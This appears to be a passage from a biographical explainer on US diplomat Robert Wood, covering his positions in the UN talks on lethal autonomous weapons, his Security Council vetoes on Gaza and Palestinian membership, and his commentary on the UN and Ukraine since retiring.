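Many critics objected on moral as well as legal grounds. Pakistan said in 2015 that machines lacked the compassion and intuition needed for decisions about life and death, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called such weapons "morally repugnant". In 2016 the US delegation accepted that the CCW should discuss ethics but insisted on separating them from legal requirements. Its later point about protecting civilians was a better answer because it gave a moral reason to develop the technology. But it depends on the weapons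 performing as promised, and it does not answer the objection that machines should not make life-and-death decisions at all.

Wareham said that guiding principles, codes of conduct and compendiums of best practice were "not the answer", and she suspected military powers of using the talks to placate the public. She pointed out that the states opposing a treaty were investing heavily in weapons with less human control. The United States replied in 2020 that "form must follow function", so states should settle the substance before choosing between a treaty and something weaker. The US delegation did bring detailed proposals and supported extra work between sessions. According to the Campaign's press release, Russia alone successfully lobbied in 2018 to cut the following year's talks from ten days to seven.

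But in November 2017 the United States had issued a briefing paper entitled "Why the U.S. Delegation Does Not Support a Ban on LAWS". A year later, when 28 countries wanted a ban, the Campaign listed the United States with Russia, Israel, Australia and South Korea as unable to support negotiating a new treaty in any forum. Washington was right to press for good testing and legal review, which could prevent some of the failures that worry critics. These measures were voluntary, though, and would not restrain a government that chose to ignore them.

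In December 2021, after Wood had left Geneva, another US official, Josh Dorosin, rejected a legally binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct, according to The Daily Star's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*. Dorosin's proposal followed from the position Wood had represented.

The CCW still has no treaty on LAWS. In 2023 its members told the GGE to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as the chair recalled in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On the second day of the group's final session, Docherty (2026), in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, urged states on behalf of Human Rights Watch to adopt the draft, which recognised the need for human control and judgment and included a means of deactivating the weapon. The group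 adopted a much weaker report in September 2026. At the review conference that ended on 21 November, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text and says the outcome lets each of them veto binding rules, though he attributes the last objections, including the one to the word "negotiate", to Russia. On this evidence the United States still resists committing to binding rules, as it did in Wood's time.

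### His remark on AI since retiring

Wood has mentioned AI at least once as a private citizen, in a March 2025 opinion article for Fox News that was mainly about Russia and China at the UN. He argued that the Trump administration should not withdraw from bodies such as the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. He wrote that the administration should "double down on its engagement" in them to prevent China from dominating critical areas such as AI and the response to future pandemics.

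UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and a government that leaves the organization has less influence over how such standards develop. Wood was concerned about which countries would shape the rules. He did not say what the rules should be or mention autonomous weapons. No public statement by him has come to light on AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) or on the risks of advanced AI, though he may have discussed them elsewhere.

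## What did he do at the UN in New York, and what has he argued since?

Wood returned to the US Mission to the United Nations in October 2022, 18 years after his first posting there. He cast at least three American vetoes in the Security Council, two against ceasefire resolutions on Gaza and one against full UN membership for Palestine. Since retiring, he has defended the Gaza vetoes, urged the Trump administration to reform the UN from inside, and criticised the administration's approach to Russia.

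### The post, the veto and his promises to the Senate

Joe Biden nominated Wood on 15 December 2021, two months after he left Geneva. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held his hearing on 23 June 2022 and approved the nomination on 19 July. He took office on 6 October.

A United Nations video listing gives his formal title as Alternate Representative, but photo captions often used a different one, as in UN Photo's *Deputy Permanent Representative of United States Briefs Press*. The deputy permanent representative is another ambassador, the mission's second-in-command. The mix-up is understandable because Wood often sat in for Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the permanent representative, in the Council.

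The Security Council has 15 members. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are permanent members, and the other ten serve two-year terms. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *US stop Gaza ceasefire Resolution at the UN Security Council*. A permanent member can therefore block a resolution alone, or abstain and let it pass.

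In his testimony Wood focused on Russia, which had invaded Ukraine four months earlier. He promised to work with other countries to "widen and deepen" Russia's isolation, and to resist Russian and Chinese efforts to reshape international law and institutions.

He also promised to pursue Biden's plans for UN reform. He wanted the UN to spend American money well, stop sexual exploitation and abuse in its peace operations, keep human rights at the core of its work and end "anti-Israel bias throughout the entire UN system". He wanted it to employ more qualified Americans too, a goal he knew the senators shared.

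### Russia and North Korea

The Council could do little to isolate Russia, because Russia has a veto. On 28 March 2024, Russia used its veto to end the work of a panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted to extend the panel for a year and China abstained, according to Associated Press (2024). The sanctions stayed in force, but the Council lost its independent reports on who was breaking them.

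Western governments said Moscow was hiding its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the West was trying to "strangle" North Korea and that sanctions had done nothing to rein in its nuclear programme. In a statement quoted in VOA's *Russia Pays Back the DPRK at the UN*, Wood called the veto "a self-interested effort to bury the panel's reporting" on Russia's own dealings with North Korea. The timing supports him, because Russia had let the panel continue every year since 2009 even though the sanctions had failed to stop the nuclear programme for most of that time.

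By October, North Korea had reportedly sent more than 10,000 soldiers to Russia. On October 30, Wood told the Council that if they entered Ukraine they would "surely return in body bags", and he advised Kim Jong Un to "think twice", according to NDTV's *North Korean Troops Who Enter Ukraine Will "Return In Body Bags"*. Kim's troops were soon fighting Ukrainian forces anyway, mostly in Russia's Kursk region.

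### The first Gaza veto, December 2023

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing more than 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Wood represented the United States at the Security Council's emergency meeting the next day. He later said that he had asked for a statement condemning Hamas and that Russia, China and a few others had refused. On 18 October the United States vetoed a Brazilian draft resolution that condemned the attack. A week later Russia and China vetoed an American draft that had ten votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Either of Two Draft Resolutions*.

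On 6 December the secretary-general, António Guterres, invoked Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets him bring a threat to international peace before the Council. On 8 December members voted on a draft from the United Arab Emirates that demanded an immediate humanitarian ceasefire, the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages, humanitarian access, and respect for international law. At least 97 countries had co-sponsored it within a day, according to United Nations (2023). Thirteen members voted in favour, Britain abstained, and Wood voted against.

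Wood said the sponsors had rushed the negotiations and ignored nearly all American recommendations. The draft did not condemn the Hamas attack, acknowledge Israel's right to defend itself, or say that the Red Cross must have access to the hostages. He objected mainly to the ceasefire itself, saying an unconditional one was "not only unrealistic but dangerous" because Hamas would stay in place and could regroup and attack again.

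The Emirati delegate, Mohamed Issa Abushahab, asked, "What is the message we are sending the Palestinians if we cannot unite?" China said it was hypocritical to condone the fighting while talking about protecting women and girls. Riyad Mansour, the Palestinian observer, warned that hundreds more people would be dead by the same time the next day.

Some countries that did not vote with Wood shared part of his criticism. Britain abstained because the draft did not condemn Hamas, and France and Ghana also wanted a condemnation but voted in favour. The harder disagreement was over what a ceasefire would mean. Switzerland understood it as a time-limited pause that left Israel's right to security intact, and Albania said it should save civilians without shielding Hamas. The draft set no time limit, so Wood's fear that Hamas would use a ceasefire to regroup was reasonable. But an amendment could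 have added a limit, and the war went on meanwhile.

### Palestinian membership, April 2024

Wood also vetoed Palestinian membership on 18 April 2024, three weeks after he had condemned Russia's veto. A United Nations (2024) photograph shows him voting against the one-sentence draft, which recommended that the General Assembly admit the State of Palestine. Twelve members voted in favour, including France, Japan and South Korea, while Britain and Switzerland abstained. The Assembly would almost certainly have agreed, since about 140 countries had already recognised Palestine, as Fortune (2024) noted.

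Wood told the Council that the vote "does not reflect opposition to Palestinian statehood", which he said could come only from direct negotiations between Israel and the Palestinians. This was long-standing American policy, but it let Israel, whose government opposed a Palestinian state, delay one indefinitely by not negotiating.

He had to defend the veto again in the General Assembly, which since 2022 has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts one. A group of countries had also asked for an emergency session on the subject, so Wood complained that the Assembly was meeting twice about the same vote and called this "an improper use" of its time, according to UN News' *Palestine*. Mansour said membership was long overdue.

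### The second Gaza veto, November 2024

The draft of 20 November 2024 came from all ten elected members of the Council, including the American allies Japan and South Korea. Guyana, which coordinated the draft, said it demanded an "immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire" and repeated the Council's demand for the immediate release of all hostages. The draft also demanded aid for all civilians in Gaza and called UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the backbone of the relief effort. The UN Security Council's *9790th meeting* (2024) records 14 votes in favour, Wood's against, and no abstentions.

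Wood said a ceasefire and the release of the hostages were "inextricably linked" and that the draft had abandoned the link. He argued that Hamas would conclude it had no need to negotiate. He said Hamas still held more than 100 hostages, seven of them Americans, and had rejected "deal after deal after deal", while Israel was ready to accept a temporary ceasefire in return for the release of some hostages. He again objected that the text did not condemn Hamas.

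Nebenzia replied that the draft did demand the hostages' release and that Wood should perhaps have read it first. This was unfair, because Wood's complaint was that the ceasefire did not depend on the release, a condition the elected members had deliberately left out. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that the ceasefire and the release should both happen at once and without conditions, since any precondition for a ceasefire was a "green light to continue the war". He said the death toll in Gaza had risen from 17,000 at the time of the December veto to nearly 44,000.

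Nebenzia also read out, almost word for word, an American statement condemning Russia's veto on Sudan earlier that week, then told members where it came from. Algeria said Israel enjoyed "immunity" in the Council. Malta called the draft the "bare minimum". Ecuador would have preferred to condemn Hamas by name but thought the draft's condemnation of all terrorist acts covered the attack. Japan was gentler and said the country casting the veto was "working tirelessly" to end the suffering.

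Britain, which had abstained a year earlier, voted in favour. Woodward said in *We voted for this resolution as an expression of our determination* that Britain wanted to end the war, stop the suffering in Gaza and free the hostages. Israel's delegate thanked the United States and said the draft would have shown that "terrorism pays". He added that Hamas had ignored four earlier resolutions demanding the hostages' release. The Palestinian observer answered that the dangerous message was the veto, which signalled to Israel that it could carry on, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Demanding Immediate Ceasefire in Gaza*.

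### When he left

Sources differ on when Wood's time in New York ended. Lee and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *French and U.K. leaders visit Trump in White House as Europe worries*, that he served until December 2024. The author's note on Wood's Fox News articles dates his service "from 2022 to 2025", and some listings give 20 January 2025, the day Biden's term ended, as his last day.

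He was still in office after Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fell from power on 8 December. He discussed Assad's fall as a serving diplomat in *Biden never weighed punishing Israel at Security Council*, an interview with JNS, a news agency that covers Jewish affairs and Israel. He may have stopped work at the mission later that month but formally kept the appointment until the change of government, which would make both dates correct.

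### Did the United States have "no choice"?

As a private citizen, Wood has continued to defend the Gaza vetoes. In a Fox News article published in June 2025, after the Trump administration vetoed another ceasefire resolution, he wrote that he had vetoed two drafts on the war. Neither draft clearly condemned Hamas, tied a ceasefire directly to the release of hostages, or mentioned Israel's right of self-defence. When other members forced votes on such texts, he argued, the United States "was left with no choice but to exercise its veto".

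The United States could have abstained, as it did in March 2024 on a resolution calling for a ceasefire during Ramadan. JNS reported that Israel strongly opposed that resolution, which did not condemn Hamas either. It was easier to accept than the November draft because it first asked for a pause of a few weeks rather than a permanent end to the fighting. The December 2023 draft was closer to the March resolution, since at least one member that voted for it understood it to mean a pause.

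Wood's account of what the vetoed resolutions would have done is also hard to follow. He wrote that they would not have produced an immediate ceasefire but "certainly would have given Hamas the time and space to rearm". If Israel had kept fighting, Hamas would have had little time or space to do so. He may have meant that the resolutions would have strengthened Hamas's position in the talks, as he had told the Council in November, but that danger is less certain and less immediate than rearmament.

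His better argument is about negotiation. The United States was working with Israel, Qatar and Egypt on a three-phase deal, which the Council had endorsed in June 2024. Those talks led to the January 2025 ceasefire, in which hostages were exchanged for prisoners, though Israel resumed the war in March 2025. The March 2024 resolution passed but had no effect, according to JNS. This is good evidence that a Council vote alone would not have stopped the war. But if the Council's demands had so little effect, letting one pass would probably have done little harm.

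Wood's own statements suggest that the vetoes came from weighing the consequences more than from a lack of options. He wrote that before each veto he and his colleagues had recognised the possible damage to America's reputation. In November 2024 he told the Council that with compromise wording from Britain the draft "should have been adopted", so the two sides were not too far apart to agree. He blamed the failure on members who did not engage seriously with American proposals, and said he had heard that some of them wanted a US veto more than an agreement.

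In the article, Wood wrote that he was "extremely disappointed" with three partners, Slovenia, Algeria and Guyana, which he accused of joining in Russian and Chinese manoeuvres to shame the United States. He left out how isolated Washington was. Japan and South Korea had co-sponsored the November draft with those three countries, and Britain and France voted for it. Wood did write that other delegates privately agreed with him but were under pressure from their capitals. Their governments' votes are public, but that claim can't be checked.

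### Reform the UN, and stay in it

Wood's other main argument in retirement is that the United States should stay in the UN and change it. In his March 2025 article, he warned that Russia and China were working together ever more closely to undermine the order the United States had helped design in 1945. He said China had put slogans such as the Belt and Road Initiative into UN documents, and had paid for young Chinese nationals to enter a UN training programme so that they would serve the Communist Party's interests inside the organisation.

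He wanted Washington to abandon "anti-UN posturing", rebuild its alliances and spend more time with the journalists who cover the UN, as he had done. He also argued that its partners "should not expect to continually vote against American policy priorities" without consequences.

The advice is practical, but Wood was too quick to treat his opponents' arguments as lies. One of the Russian and Chinese "falsehoods" he listed was the claim that the United States uses unilateral sanctions to impose its will. Washington does use sanctions to make other governments change their policies, and many developing countries object to them for reasons of their own. Wood acknowledged that Russia and China also used the war in Gaza to win support in those countries, which the vetoes he cast must have made easier.

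He put more stress on antisemitism in an April 2025 interview with JNS, *Next envoy must repel Jew-hatred ‘hemorrhaging’ at UN, says retired diplomat*. Wood said the next American ambassador should begin by ridding the UN of antisemitism, "because the entire building is hemorrhaging with it". This was much stronger than the "anti-Israel bias" of his Senate testimony, though he had already spoken of "a real stream of antisemitism" in December, while still in office. He gave no examples in the published interview. In his June article he listed "blatant antisemitism" among the reasons the Council could not agree on Gaza, but he did not say which delegates or officials he meant. The charge also does not explain why so many American allies voted for the November draft.

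He nevertheless disagreed with Republicans who wanted to leave the UN. "If we didn't have it we'd have to create it," he said. He told JNS that fighting antisemitism was a core reason to stay, and called for a thorough review of the whole UN system to see that taxpayers were getting their money's worth. In December he had described UNRWA as irreplaceable, while insisting that the UN investigate whether Hamas members worked there.

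The administration has mostly done the opposite. Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization in January 2025 and announced in July that it would leave UNESCO. The administration also refused to pay the country's compulsory UN dues that year.

### On Ukraine and the Board of Peace

Wood has criticized Trump more openly in comments to the Associated Press. In February 2025, three years after Russia invaded Ukraine, Trump called the Ukrainian president a dictator and falsely blamed Kyiv for the war. The United States also proposed a UN resolution that, unlike the one from Ukraine and the European Union, did not demand an immediate Russian withdrawal. Wood told Lee and Madhani that the administration should change direction "because this isn't going to work". "Let's not kid ourselves: Russia started this war", he said, adding that rewriting the story would not serve the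 United States or its allies. He had said much the same about Russia's responsibility while in office, but this position now conflicted with US policy.

The second comment, from January 2026, was about the Board of Peace, a group of invited world leaders chaired by Trump. The Security Council had authorised the board the previous November to oversee the ceasefire in Gaza, but Trump began to describe it as a mediator for other conflicts too, which could make it a rival to the Council. The comment appeared in Associated Press' *Trump's Board of Peace poses latest in a series of US challenges* (2026).

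If Trump meant to replace the Council, Wood told the Associated Press, "I don't think there's going to be a lot of interest." He said countries were too divided to build something new and most of the developing world valued the UN highly. He called it "the best instrument we have, given all its warts". France, Norway, Sweden and Slovenia had already declined to join the board. Eight Muslim countries, including Qatar and Pakistan, had accepted but tied their support to its original mission in Gaza.

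Events soon proved Wood right. The Associated Press later reported that major powers had rejected a wider mandate for the board and recommitted themselves to the UN. No later press comments by Wood have been found.
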